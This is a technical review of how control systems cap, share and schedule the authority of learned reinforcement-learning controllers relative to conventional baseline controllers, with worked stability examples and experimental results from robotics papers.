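# Limiting and Scaling the Authority of Learned Components in Reinforcement Learning Control

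## Controllers, learned policies and what authority means

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, and engineers use it to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines. A controller trained this way can outperform one designed by hand, but it can also fail badly in situations its training did not cover. One way to keep the benefit while containing the failures is to have the trained controller propose commands while a separate mechanism determines how much each proposal changes what the machine does. This degree of influence is the trained controller's authority. The mechanisms that cap, raise and withdraw authority draw on control engineering and machine learning, which use different terms for many of the same things.

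### The control loop

Control engineers call the thing they want to control the plant, whether it is a room, a drone or a chemical reactor. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the plant, and the controller turns sensor signals into actuator signals. A thermostat, for example, compares the measured temperature with the desired one and switches the heating on or off, so the room stays near the target even when someone opens a door or the weather changes.

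The state of the plant is the set of variables that describes it at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a drone. The command is what the controller sends to the actuators. If $s_t$ is the state at time step $t$ and $u_t$ the command, the plant evolves as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $f$ stands for the plant's dynamics and $\eta_t$ for a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A feedback controller reads the state before it chooses each command, so the command affects the state and the state affects the next command. Engineers call this circle a closed loop.

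FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a textbook on feedback, defines a loop as stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Feedback alone does not guarantee stability, because a controller that corrects too hard or too late can turn a small error into growing swings. This can happen when someone adjusts a shower at the end of a long pipe.

Conventional controllers usually come from a formula. The common PID controller adds up three terms, which depend on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a linear approximation of the plant, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Bu_t$, and uses the rule $u_t = -Ks_t$, with $K$ chosen to minimise the total cost

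$$\sum_t \left(s_t^\top W s_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right).$$

The designer picks the weights $W$ and $R$ to set how much deviation from the target matters compared with effort. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule also gives stability. Under the optimal rule, the cost still to come falls at each step by exactly that step's cost, like stored energy draining away, and the state settles at the target. The proof is for the linear model, so it applies to the real plant only where the model is close enough.

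### Reinforcement learning in brief

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats reinforcement learning as optimal control for plants whose dynamics $f$ are unknown and do not have to be written down. The training program runs a policy on the plant or a simulation of it, records what happened, adjusts the policy and runs it again.

A policy is a rule that maps observed states to commands, and in current work it is usually a neural network. At each step, a reward scores the state and the command with a number, the negative of what control engineers call a cost. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the command, called an action in machine learning. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives early rewards more weight than late ones.

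Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, next to the policy. The critic estimates the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing with the current policy:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s')$ the reward to expect from there on. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with high critic estimates, then updates the critic to match the changed policy. Some mechanisms for scaling authority use these estimates to decide when to trust a proposal, so it matters that the critic is itself a product of the training data. Its estimates deserve least trust in states that the data rarely contain.

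Training also needs exploration, which means trying actions that may turn out worse than the best one found so far. On a physical machine, a bad trial can break something. Simulators remove that danger, and they are fast. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, in 4,096 parallel simulations. They completed 200 million time steps in about half an hour, which would have taken a single real aircraft weeks of continuous flight. During deployment, which follows training, the policy runs the real machine, usually with its weights fixed and its exploration switched off.

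### Better on average, worse in unfamiliar states

The case for using learned policies is strongest where machines operate near their physical limits. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on autonomous racing, reviews work on vehicles about to lose grip and finds that reinforcement learning has outperformed both expert humans and model predictive control. Model predictive control is a conventional method that uses a model of the system to replan a sequence of commands at every step. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo, a learned policy was the first to reach superhuman lap times. It trained on a reward for progress along the track, with a penalty for hitting walls. Model predictive controllers for racing pursue much the same objective through a planner, whereas training optimised the policy for it directly.

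Comparisons like these can unfairly favour the learned policy. Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier quadrotor studies had often trained the policy on the exact task while leaving the conventional controller with hand-set gains and no information about the path ahead. When they gave both controllers the same objective, practice trajectories and preview of the path, most of the gap closed. The policy's average position error was 0.119 metres, against 0.158 for the conventional controller. The policy recovered faster from a large initial error but kept a small permanent offset, while the conventional controller's error went to zero. Speed mattered in a ball-catching test on a simulated quadrotor with a fixed arm. With about 0.8 seconds to reach the ball, the better of two learned policies caught 72% of the balls and the conventional controller caught 30%; with two seconds, all three caught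 at least 94%.

In the same study, a policy failed outside its training conditions. Kunapuli and colleagues trained it in a simulator that left out how motors respond and saturate, then tested it in a simulator that included both. Its average reward was 2.9 out of a possible 15, and its position error grew to 0.86 metres. A policy trained with realistic motors scored 13.1 in the same test. The conventional controller scored almost the same whether it was tuned on the simplified aircraft (12.7) or the realistic one (12.6).

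This pattern arises because training improves the policy only under the conditions in the trials, weighted by how often they occur. Under other conditions, the network still outputs commands, but they are untested. A conventional controller has far fewer adjustable parameters, and its fixed structure acts to counter the error in any state.

CartPole shows the trade-off within a single task. A pole is hinged on top of a cart, and the controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared pre-trained agents from a public library with an LQR at different starting angles of the pole. They scored every controller by the same kind of quadratic cost that an LQR minimises. They also handicapped the LQR by designing it for a cart and pole twice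 as heavy as the real ones.

At small starting angles, agents trained with two algorithms, TRPO and ARS, had lower costs than the LQR. Their costs rose with the angle, and at large angles the LQR had the lower cost. Agents from two other algorithms, A2C and PPO, became unstable at large angles. The standard version of CartPole ends a trial once the pole leans more than about 12 degrees, so pretrained agents have had little training in recovering from larger angles. The LQR's linear model replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, which is still accurate to within 3% at 0.4 radians (23 degrees). CartPole is a toy problem, and a different agent would move the crossing point, but the comparison does show that the better controller can depend on the state, and that even a rough conventional design can be better in the states closest to failure.

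A policy can also reach unfamiliar states because its environment changes. Li and colleagues trained an agent to allocate power among electric-car chargers, using records from a garage in the summer of 2019. On data from later that year, the agent earned an average total reward of 1,602, compared with 1,489 for a policy that combined it with an LQR. By the summer of 2021, working from home had spread out drivers' arrival times, and the agent earned 1,540 while the combined policy earned 1,951.

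### Proposing a command and executing it

Average performance is a poor guide to how much control a policy should have. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a large pre-trained network's strong benchmark score does not establish that the vehicle or robot using it behaves correctly or fails safely as a whole. They recommend using such models as constrained assistants, with independent checks on their outputs wherever engineers can specify what a correct output is.

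Such a design separates proposing a command from executing it, which an ordinary controller does in one step. The learned policy proposes a command, $u_L$, and a baseline controller, usually the existing conventional one, computes its own command, $u_b$. A rule then combines the two or selects one to produce the executed command, $u$, which is sent to the plant. The learned policy's authority is how far it can move $u$ from $u_b$, the command the plant would have received without it. Authority ranges from none, where $u = u_b$ whatever the policy proposes, to full, where $u = u_L$.

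The control system around the policy determines its authority in this sense, so the same network, with the same weights, can have a little authority in one configuration and a lot in another. Authority also differs from influence, since a policy with full authority changes nothing if it agrees with the baseline. Limiting each command does not by itself limit where the plant ends up, because small departures add up. For example, one degree of extra steering, held for long enough, takes a car out of its lane.

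### Where a limit can act

The most direct limit is on the size of the learned policy's correction, or residual. The system clips the correction to a maximum magnitude $\varepsilon$ before adding it to the baseline command $u_b$, so the final command $u$ satisfies $|u - u_b| \le \varepsilon$. A softer version multiplies the correction by a fixed coefficient. In *BORA* (2026), a robot's main controller is a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and a fixed coefficient sets how strongly a small add-on network can adjust those movements.

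A designer can instead give the policy a share, $\lambda$, of a weighted average:

$$u = \lambda u_L + (1-\lambda)u_b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u - u_b = \lambda\,(u_L - u_b).$$

A share and a cap have different effects when the policy's proposal is extreme. Suppose the baseline turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and the policy proposes 30. A share of 0.25 gives 15 degrees, and a cap of 3 degrees gives 13. If a fault makes the policy propose 90 degrees, the share gives 30 and the cap still gives 13. With a share, the command moves away from the baseline in proportion to the disagreement, so a share sets a firm bound only if something else bounds the proposals. A share also averages the two controllers, and Li and colleagues prove that the average of two stabilising controllers can be unstable.

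Limits can also depend on the state, so that the policy has full authority inside a region where a safe controller could still take over and loses it at the edge. The Simplex architecture works similarly, pairing a high-performance controller with a monitor and a verified safe controller. The CartPole results suggest why this is attractive, because a fixed share gives up some of the policy's advantage at small angles and still lets the policy influence the control action at large ones.

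Authority can also change over time. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) executes either the baseline's command or the learned policy's at each training step. The baseline supplies most commands at first, and the learned policy supplies all of them after a set transition time.

Someone or something has to hold the right to change these limits, and that right is itself a form of authority. For safety purposes, a policy that could raise its own cap from 3 degrees to 20 has a cap of 20. In some designs for automated driving, the driver can shift control towards or away from the machine, while the machine can only suggest a shift.

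### Permanent and temporary limits

Some limits are meant to be temporary. Bolychev and colleagues call their baseline a "competence scaffold" because it keeps the plant reaching its goal while the learned policy is still poor, and the finished network runs without it. They contrast this with safety filters and shields, which stay in place for as long as the machine runs. Residual designs also keep the baseline permanently, because their learned policy only corrects the baseline's command.

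With a temporary limit, safety in deployment depends entirely on what the policy learned. Bolychev and colleagues derive a lower bound, under stated assumptions, on the probability that their policy still reaches the goal after the baseline is removed. The bound allows for some loss when that happens, and the method does not guarantee that the policy will respect safety constraints. A permanent limit continues to protect the system, but it requires maintaining two controllers and restricts the learned policy even where that policy is right. A limit can also begin only at deployment, as when Li and colleagues attach an LQR to trained agents.

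### When the trusted part is also a learned policy

So far the baseline has been conventional and the limited part learned, but both can be learned. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) starts from a walking policy for a four-legged robot, trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. This frozen policy supplies $u_b$. Engineers may freeze a policy because they have already tested or certified it. When the ground or the robot changes, a second component learns a correction during operation, and the limits apply to this second component.

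In one simulated test, ground friction suddenly rose to 2.1 times its normal value. The frozen policy alone did not regain half of the lost performance in the remaining 4,500 steps. Neither did the frozen policy with an unregulated correction, even with four times as many internal features in the correction. With limits on the correction's size and direction, and rules that adjusted its strength, recovery took 189 steps on average. One of those rules raises the correction's authority as performance drops, up to a maximum that the designers fixed in advance, and lowers it as the robot recovers. An earlier paper from the same group, *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), uses the same idea so that the robot returns to the frozen policy's behavior in normal conditions.

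Jayasinghe and colleagues assume that the frozen policy still roughly stabilises the robot after the change. They report observing this in a range of conditions but do not prove it. When they weakened the simulated robot's actuators beyond that range, the robot failed both with and without the correction.

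## Capping the size of the learned correction

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of adding a learned correction to a fixed controller back to feedback error learning, a method from 1988. In 2018, two groups independently developed the version that trains the correction by reinforcement learning.

### Residual reinforcement learning

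In residual reinforcement learning, the plant receives

$$u = u_b + r,$$

where $r$ is the learned policy's residual, not the reward.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A conventional controller can move the gripper to a given place, but friction and contact between the blocks are hard to model, so they left that part to a learned policy. With the standing blocks aligned, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, with or without the learned policy. When they tilted the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the two together succeeded in 15. After about three hours of training on the real robot, the policy had learned to nudge the blocks into place.

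Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, point out that the learning algorithm can treat the baseline as part of the plant. The algorithm chooses $r$ and the plant responds to $u_b + r$, so any standard method can train the policy, even when the baseline is a hand-written program with no gradients. They initialized the last layer of the network to zero so that the system starts out behaving exactly like the baseline. They then trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold, because an untrained critic can make a good policy worse.

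Both precautions protect only the start of training. The formula puts no limit on $r$, so a trained policy could cancel the baseline's command and substitute its own. A cap prevents this. It can apply to each actuator separately, $|r_j| \le \varepsilon_j$, or to the overall size of the correction, $\|r\| \le \varepsilon$. If the policy outputs corrections of 3 and 1 for two motors, a cap of 1 on each motor gives 1 and 1, which changes the direction of the correction. An overall cap of 1 shrinks both in proportion, to 0.95 and 0.32. Separate caps can also allow a larger overall correction, about $3.5\varepsilon$ on a robot with twelve joints and a cap of $\varepsilon$ on each.

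### How large the cap can be

A plant with a single state variable shows how the safe cap depends on the baseline. Let $x$ be the deviation from the target, and let

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t.$$

Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The baseline $u_b = -0.7x$ turns this into

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + r_t.$$

The baseline now halves the deviation at every step, and the residual adds at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the residual always pushes outwards by the full $\varepsilon$, and the deviation approaches $\varepsilon + \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 + \dots = 2\varepsilon$. If $|x|$ must stay within 1, the cap $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.5. This bound holds for any network, however badly trained, so nobody has to verify the network.

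It does not hold for every plant. If wear or a heavier load changes the plant to $1.6x + u$, the same baseline gives $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + r_t$. Deviations then shrink by only a tenth per step, the worst-case deviation grows to $10\varepsilon$, and the permissible cap falls to 0.1. Keeping the old cap of 0.5 would allow deviations of up to 5. If the plant changes to $1.7x + u$, the baseline no longer shrinks deviations, and no cap above zero bounds them.

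A cap also limits useful corrections. Suppose a steady wind pushes the original plant by 0.8 per step. Without a correction, $x$ settles at 1.6. A correction of $-0.8$ would bring it to zero, but a cap of 0.5 leaves it at 0.6. A cap of zero would prevent the policy from doing harm but leave $x$ outside the permitted range, because staying within 1 requires a correction of at least 0.3 against the wind. The usable caps here run from 0.3 to 0.5. Even with these caps, $x$ leaves the permitted range if a faulty policy pushes with the wind as hard as the cap allows, settling at 2.6 when the cap is 0.5.

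### When the baseline works against the correction

A feedback controller responds to a deviation whatever its cause, so it treats a residual much like a gust of wind. In the example, this response keeps $x$ within $2\varepsilon$, but it also resists corrections that are right.

Suppose a badly calibrated camera puts the baseline's target two millimetres off, and the learned policy has to hold the arm away from that target. If the baseline has an integral term, as PID controllers do, that term grows while the arm is off the baseline's target, until it cancels the correction. In the scalar example, subtracting a tenth of the accumulated deviation from the baseline's command brings $x$ back to zero under any constant $r$. The policy could keep raising $r$ to offset the integral term, but only up to the cap.

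*Residual Robot Learning for Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) describes an earlier peg-insertion system with this problem, in which feedback inside the low-level controller kept the learning algorithm from improving its policy. The remedy was to modify the signals the policy used.

Another remedy is to give the two components different jobs. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, worked with a six-joint arm whose baseline already included a disturbance observer, which compares the torque sent to the joints with the resulting motion and attributes the difference to outside forces. The observer's filter passes only changes slower than about 1.8 cycles per second. Kim and colleagues rewarded the learned policy mainly for matching the part of the disturbance that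 the observer missed, so that the two components would not try to correct the same error.

### Setting the cap by experiment

Designers often find the cap by trial. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses frozen large networks trained to imitate demonstrations as its baselines. Such networks tend to fail when small errors build up until the robot reaches states the demonstrations never covered, and a small adjustment can often bring it back. A small second network produces the residual. A squashing function keeps each component of that network's output between $-1$ and 1, and multiplying by a constant $\alpha$ then limits its magnitude to $\alpha$. Early in training, the system applies the residual with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps.

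This method raised the frozen networks to near-perfect success across eight simulated manipulation tasks when the residual network received exact positions rather than camera images. Residual learning without the cap and the schedule improved one type of baseline on three of six tasks and did poorly with the other type. These tasks give a reward only when the robot succeeds, and large random corrections ruin precise movements, so an uncapped policy may never produce a success to learn from. The cap therefore helped the policy learn, apart from any safety benefit.

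Yuan and colleagues found that too small a cap could limit final performance and too large a cap slowed learning. Between these extremes, the exact value mattered little. Final success was similar for caps from 0.03 to 0.1 in a block-stacking task and from 0.1 to 0.5 in a chair-pushing task. The two ranges overlap only at 0.1, so a value that suits one task can be wrong for another. As a starting point for the cap, they use the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations.

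Yang and Das (2026), in *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*, also found that a middle cap worked best. In their simulation, a magnetic microrobot pushes a cell along a curve through flowing liquid. The baseline is a model predictive controller, and the learned policy can act only while the robot touches the cell. They trained one policy for each of three caps on the correction, set as fractions of the robot's top speed, and tested each policy in 20 runs. With a 5% cap, the cell covered 30% of the course on average. With a 15% cap it finished every run, and with a 30% cap it covered 92% on average.

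The 5% cap failed because it allowed a correction of only 2.5 pixels per second, while the flow could reach 10.8. Yang and Das attribute the lower reliability at 30% to occasional over-correction. But they trained only one policy per cap, so some of the gap between 100% and 92% could come from chance differences in training.

### Computing the cap from a stability analysis

Kim and colleagues derived their cap from the baseline instead, with an argument like the one for the scalar plant. Let $x$ now stand for the tracking errors in the position and speed of all six joints. The baseline computes a predicted cost at each step. Without disturbances this cost falls by at least $c\|x\|^2$, and a disturbance of size $d$ raises it by at most $\gamma_0 d$. A correction is safe as long as the rise does not exceed the fall. After reserving some of this margin for the disturbance that the observer misses,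 they obtain

$$\|r\| \le \frac{c}{\gamma_0}\left(\|x\|^2 - R^2\right)$$

whenever the error $\|x\|$ is larger than a chosen radius $R$. Inside that radius the cap is zero, which prevents needless small corrections near the target. Outside it, the cap grows with the error.

The exact formula was too strict to use. With the measured constants ($c = 9.65$, $\gamma_0 = 2.02$, $R = 0.05$), it permits a correction of about 0.04 newton-metres for an error of 0.1, while the disturbances to be corrected were on the scale of whole newton-metres. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the cap by 3.5 and added a ceiling of 3 newton-metres. This weakens the guarantee, because by their formula the radius within which the error is sure to settle becomes $\sqrt{R^2 + 3\gamma_0/c}$, or about 0.79, sixteen times the original.

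The guarantee also depends on the two inequalities holding in some region. Kim and colleagues assume that this region exists but do not compute it. They took the constants from the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated data, so some recorded steps were worse than the constants allow.

Kim and colleagues tested the relaxed cap in simulation by replacing the learned policy with one that always pushed as hard as it could in the same direction as the disturbance. The error stayed within the predicted bound, whereas without the cap it grew well beyond that of the baseline alone. During training, reward collapsed only in the uncapped version, which took tens of iterations to recover. On the real arm, with an added weight and an artificial vibration, the residual cut the average error on a circular path from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres over ten trials. On a figure-eight, the error fell from 27.8 to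 23.1 millimetres.

### The Stability Alignment Gate

The caps discussed so far limit only the size of a correction. The Stability Alignment Gate, which Jayasinghe and colleagues designed for the frozen walking policy described earlier, also takes into account the correction's direction and how well the robot is doing. A simple learner driven by tracking errors proposes each correction.

It sets the overall strength with a gain $g_t$, which depends on performance:

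$$g_t = g_{\min} + k\,\frac{J^* - J_t}{J^* - J_{\min} + \xi}.$$

Here $J_t$ is a smoothed measure of current performance, $J^*$ is its normal level, $J_{\min}$ is its lowest level since the drop began, and $\xi$ is a constant added to the denominator. The gate keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. The fraction is close to 1 at the worst point of a drop, where the gain is highest, and about a half when the robot has regained half of the loss. Because the formula measures performance against the worst point of the same drop, a mild drop raises the gain about as much as a severe one, unless the drop is so small that $\xi$ matters.

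A second gain acts on each joint separately. It increases by a fixed amount at each step where that joint's tracking error exceeds a threshold, again up to a maximum.

The direction rule compares the sign of each joint's correction with the sign of the frozen policy's command. If the signs match, the correction passes unchanged. If they differ, the gate multiplies the correction by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.25$, for example, a command of 0.4 and a correction of $-0.2$ add up to 0.35 instead of 0.2. The gate still allows some opposition because a changed robot may need a smaller command than the frozen policy gives.

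Finally, the gate clips the result to a cap for each joint and a cap on the overall size, so neither gain can push the correction past those limits.

#### Simulated results

The main tests used a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and at step 500 the experimenters weakened the actuators, added mass or raised the friction. They tested each change at six severities and ran 30 trials for each of the 18 conditions. They measured how long the robot took to regain half of the reward it had lost. With 15% more mass, the frozen policy took 1,950 steps and the version with the gate took 168. On a simulated two-legged Cassie robot with 40% more friction, recovery time fell from 2,800 steps to 142. The gains were smaller on a humanoid, where recovery time fell from 465 steps to 373 with 30% more friction.

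Jayasinghe and colleagues also repeated the friction test described earlier while adding the gate's parts one at a time:

| Limits on the correction | Steps to recover (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | More than 4,500 |
| Caps on size | 3,834 ± 403 |
| Caps and direction rule | 448 ± 138 |
| Caps, direction rule and performance-dependent gain | 409 ± 397 |
| Full gate, with separate gains for each joint | 189 ± 90 |

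The caps alone helped only a little. The direction rule made by far the largest difference. In the test with added mass, removing it from the full gate lengthened recovery from 168 steps to 3,367. The performance-dependent gain saved 39 steps on average, which is small compared with the variation between trials, so the table gives little support for raising overall authority as performance falls. However, the separate joint gains, which respond to persistent errors, shortened recovery.

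#### Where other methods recovered sooner

When the actuators lost 24% of their strength, the robot with the gate took 3,962 steps to regain half of the performance it had lost, and seven rival methods were faster. Two of these, both conventional adaptive controllers, took 2,442 and 2,230 steps but settled at less than half of their performance before the fault, compared with 67% for the gate. Three other rivals recovered faster than the gate and also settled at a higher level. One of them, PEARL, whose training had included varied dynamics, took 3,512 steps and settled at 91%.

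#### Hardware and theory

The hardware evidence is weaker. On a ViperX robot arm with weakened actuators, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps over ten trials. The standard deviations were 244 and 186, so if the trials were independent, the difference is only about one standard error. With a dead zone in the actuators, the average fell from 556 to 528 steps. Jayasinghe and colleagues also ran a single trial on a wheeled robot but draw no quantitative conclusions from it.

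The paper proves that the direction rule never increases the size of a correction, leaves its agreeing part unchanged and shrinks its opposing part by the factor $\kappa$. It describes this result as "not a stability theorem". The result concerns only agreement with the frozen policy's command, so it is useful only while that command still roughly stabilises the robot. Whether a correction counts as agreeing or opposing also depends on the coordinates, so moving a joint's zero point can switch the same physical correction from agreeing to opposing.

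### Raising authority when performance drops

Both the gate and Kim and colleagues' cap give the learned component more authority when control is poor, with good reason. A larger correction may be necessary when an outside force pushes the machine off course, but when the baseline is working well, a correction adds little and can disturb it. The scalar plant also tolerates larger corrections at larger deviations. The baseline halves $x$ at each step, so a correction of up to $0.5|x|$ cannot make the deviation grow.

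But performance can also drop because the plant has changed, and then the safe amount of authority shrinks. After the change to $1.6x + u$, only corrections of up to $0.1|x|$ are sure not to make things worse. If the wind of 0.8 also blows, keeping $x$ within 1 takes a correction of at least 0.7, but protecting against a faulty policy requires a cap of at most 0.1, so no fixed cap does both. Raising authority in this situation means relying on the correction being right, at a time when the baseline is least able to contain a wrong one.

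The learned correction may even be causing the drop in performance. A rule that responds only to performance would then increase the correction's gain, lowering performance further, until the gain reached its maximum. The fixed caps therefore matter even though they contributed little to recovery speed in the friction test.

*SUN* (2026), a system in which an AI agent adjusts the settings for robot training, uses the opposite rule. If the success rate falls by half after a peak, the agent is instructed to introduce the residual more slowly and sometimes to lower its final strength. It may give the residual more authority if success has been low and flat from the start. The two rules suit different circumstances. In training, the baseline and the simulated world usually stay the same, so the residual is the likely cause of a collapse. After a sudden change in a working robot, the residual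 is the part that can adapt. A falling performance score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

### Bounded corrections on a real robot

Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion*, tested small learned corrections on pushing a book into a gap on a shelf, a task where millimetres matter. The baseline follows geometric rules. At each update, the learned policy can move the book at most 2 millimetres along the slot, 1 millimetre sideways and 1.5 millimetres vertically, and turn it by at most about a third of a degree. The real robot updates 20 times a second, so a policy that always pushed sideways could command 20 millimetres of movement in one second. The baseline's own corrections and a separate limit on the combined command would have to contain that movement.

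In simulation, with 3 millimetres of clearance, the baseline succeeded in 27% of trials and the combination in 93%. A policy trained without the baseline never succeeded. On a real xArm7 robot, Liu and colleagues ran each controller once in the same 30 conditions. The baseline succeeded in 8 and the combination in 19. Only one of the two succeeded in 15 of the conditions, and in 13 of those it was the combination. If the controllers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

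The combination still often failed when gaps were tight. In the tightest physical arrangement, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 1 for the baseline. In simulation, its success rate fell to 54% with 2 millimetres of clearance and 9% with 1 millimetre.

The learned policy also decides when to release the book, and the millimetre limit on its movements doesn't restrict that decision. In simulation, the baseline alone sometimes reached the shelf and stalled without releasing the book. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the small movements and the learned release, and part of the improvement may come from the release decision, which the policy fully controls.

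In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) added a correction to a policy trained in simulation, training the correction on a real robot for half an hour per task. Success on ten assembly tasks reached 95–100%, a relative improvement of 38% over the simulation policy. Their correction network receives the baseline's command as an input, whereas Yuan and colleagues usually had better results without it. For corrections learned from a human operator's interventions, Guo, Dong and colleagues prove that with this input, the baseline's contribution cancels and learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole command from scratch.

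Corrections can also be limited in time. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a detector trained on human interventions switches the residual on only when a correction seems necessary. During the robot's own exploration, the residual was on for 8.5% of time steps in a marker-insertion task and 21.3% in a cup-stacking task.

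## Giving the learned policy a share of the command

Where a cap limits the size of the learned correction, a share fixes the learned policy's fraction of the command, $u = (1-\lambda)u_b + \lambda u_L$. The scalar plant from the previous section, $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with the baseline $u_b = -0.7x$, shows how the two limits differ. Suppose a badly trained policy proposes $u_L = 0.3x$, which pushes the plant away from its target. The plant then follows

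$$x_{t+1} = (0.5+\lambda)x_t.$$

With a share below 0.5, deviations still shrink to zero. With a share of 0.6 they grow by 10% per step, so a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 49 steps and keeps growing. Under a cap of 0.5, the same policy pushes $x$ to 1 and no further. The cap bounds the error but lets it persist. A small enough share removes the error, but a larger one leaves it unbounded because the learned part of the command grows with the deviation.

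The limit on the share depends on the policy. If the policy proposes $4.3x$ instead of $0.3x$, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes more extreme. No share above zero is therefore safe for every network, unlike the cap in the previous section.

Giving the learned policy a share of the command also weakens the baseline. If the learned policy breaks down and outputs zero, the plant receives only $(1-\lambda)$ of the baseline's command and follows $x_{t+1} = (0.5+0.7\lambda)x_t$. Above a share of about 0.71, the remaining feedback is too weak to stabilise the plant. With a learned residual, an output of zero would leave the baseline's command unchanged.

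### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

On a plant with one state variable, averaging two stabilising linear controllers is safe. If one multiplies the deviation by 0.5 at each step and the other by $-0.3$, their average multiplies it by a factor between those two. This reasoning does not hold for plants with two or more state variables.

Li and colleagues prove this for linear plants, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, with at least two state variables and as many independent actuators as state variables. For almost any linear baseline, $u = -K_1x$, and any share strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second linear controller, $u = -K_2x$, that stabilises the plant on its own but makes it unstable when averaged with the baseline at that share.

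A small example shows how this happens. Under a linear controller, the state evolves as $x_{t+1} = Fx_t$ with $F = A - BK$, and averaging two commands averages their matrices $F$. Suppose the baseline and the learned policy give

$$F_b = \begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_L = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The baseline erases the first variable and replaces it with four times the second. Starting from $(0,1)$, the state goes to $(4,0)$ and then to $(0,0)$. The learned policy does the same with the variables swapped, so each controller brings any state to zero within two steps. Their average is

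$$F = \begin{pmatrix}0&4(1-\lambda)\\4\lambda&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear plant is stable when the spectral radius of its matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Here the spectral radius is $4\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$, which exceeds 1 for every share between about 0.067 and 0.933. With equal shares, the state goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,8)$, doubling in size at every step. Neither controller now erases its variable completely, so the deviation passes back and forth between the two variables and grows each time. Replacing the fours with elevens makes even a share of 1% unstable.

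A slow handover would be disastrous here, because a share that rose evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps would spend about 866 of them in the unstable range. A single abrupt switch would be harmless, since the new controller brings any state to zero in two steps. But switching between the controllers at every step can be worse than averaging their commands. Starting from $(0,1)$, the state goes to $(4,0)$ and then to $(0,16)$.

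The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that for each baseline and share, some stabilising linear controller makes the average unstable, but it does not show how often a trained policy would do so. Its statement also omits a necessary exception. If the baseline shrinks deviations by the same factor in all directions, averaging it with another stabilising linear controller is always safe. The theorem also does not apply to the many machines that have fewer actuators than state variables, such as CartPole, which has one actuator and four state variables. Averaging can still fail on these machines.

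Li and colleagues discuss an earlier method that averages two controllers' commands and guarantees stability if the commands never differ by more than a fixed amount, a condition that works like a cap. They object that the commands may differ widely when the state is far from the target, and that combining two controllers brings little benefit if they are already similar.

### A share that can only fall

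Their own method, the adaptive $\lambda$-confident policy, changes the share during operation. It starts with full authority for the learned policy, $\lambda_0 = 1$, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute a candidate share $\lambda'$ from the data so far.
2. If $\lambda'$ is positive and the previous share is above a fixed step $\alpha$, set $\lambda_t = \min\{\lambda', \lambda_{t-1}-\alpha\}$. Otherwise set the share to zero.
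3. Send the plant the average of the two commands with share $\lambda_t$.

The share therefore falls by at least $\alpha$ per step until it reaches zero or the plant reaches its target exactly, after which it stays constant. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the baseline has full control within ten steps. The share passes through any unstable range in a limited time and never returns to it.

The candidate share measures how useful the policy's departures from the baseline have been. For a plant with one state variable and one actuator, the formula reduces to

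$$\lambda' = \frac{\sum_s c_s d_s}{\sum_s c_s^2},$$

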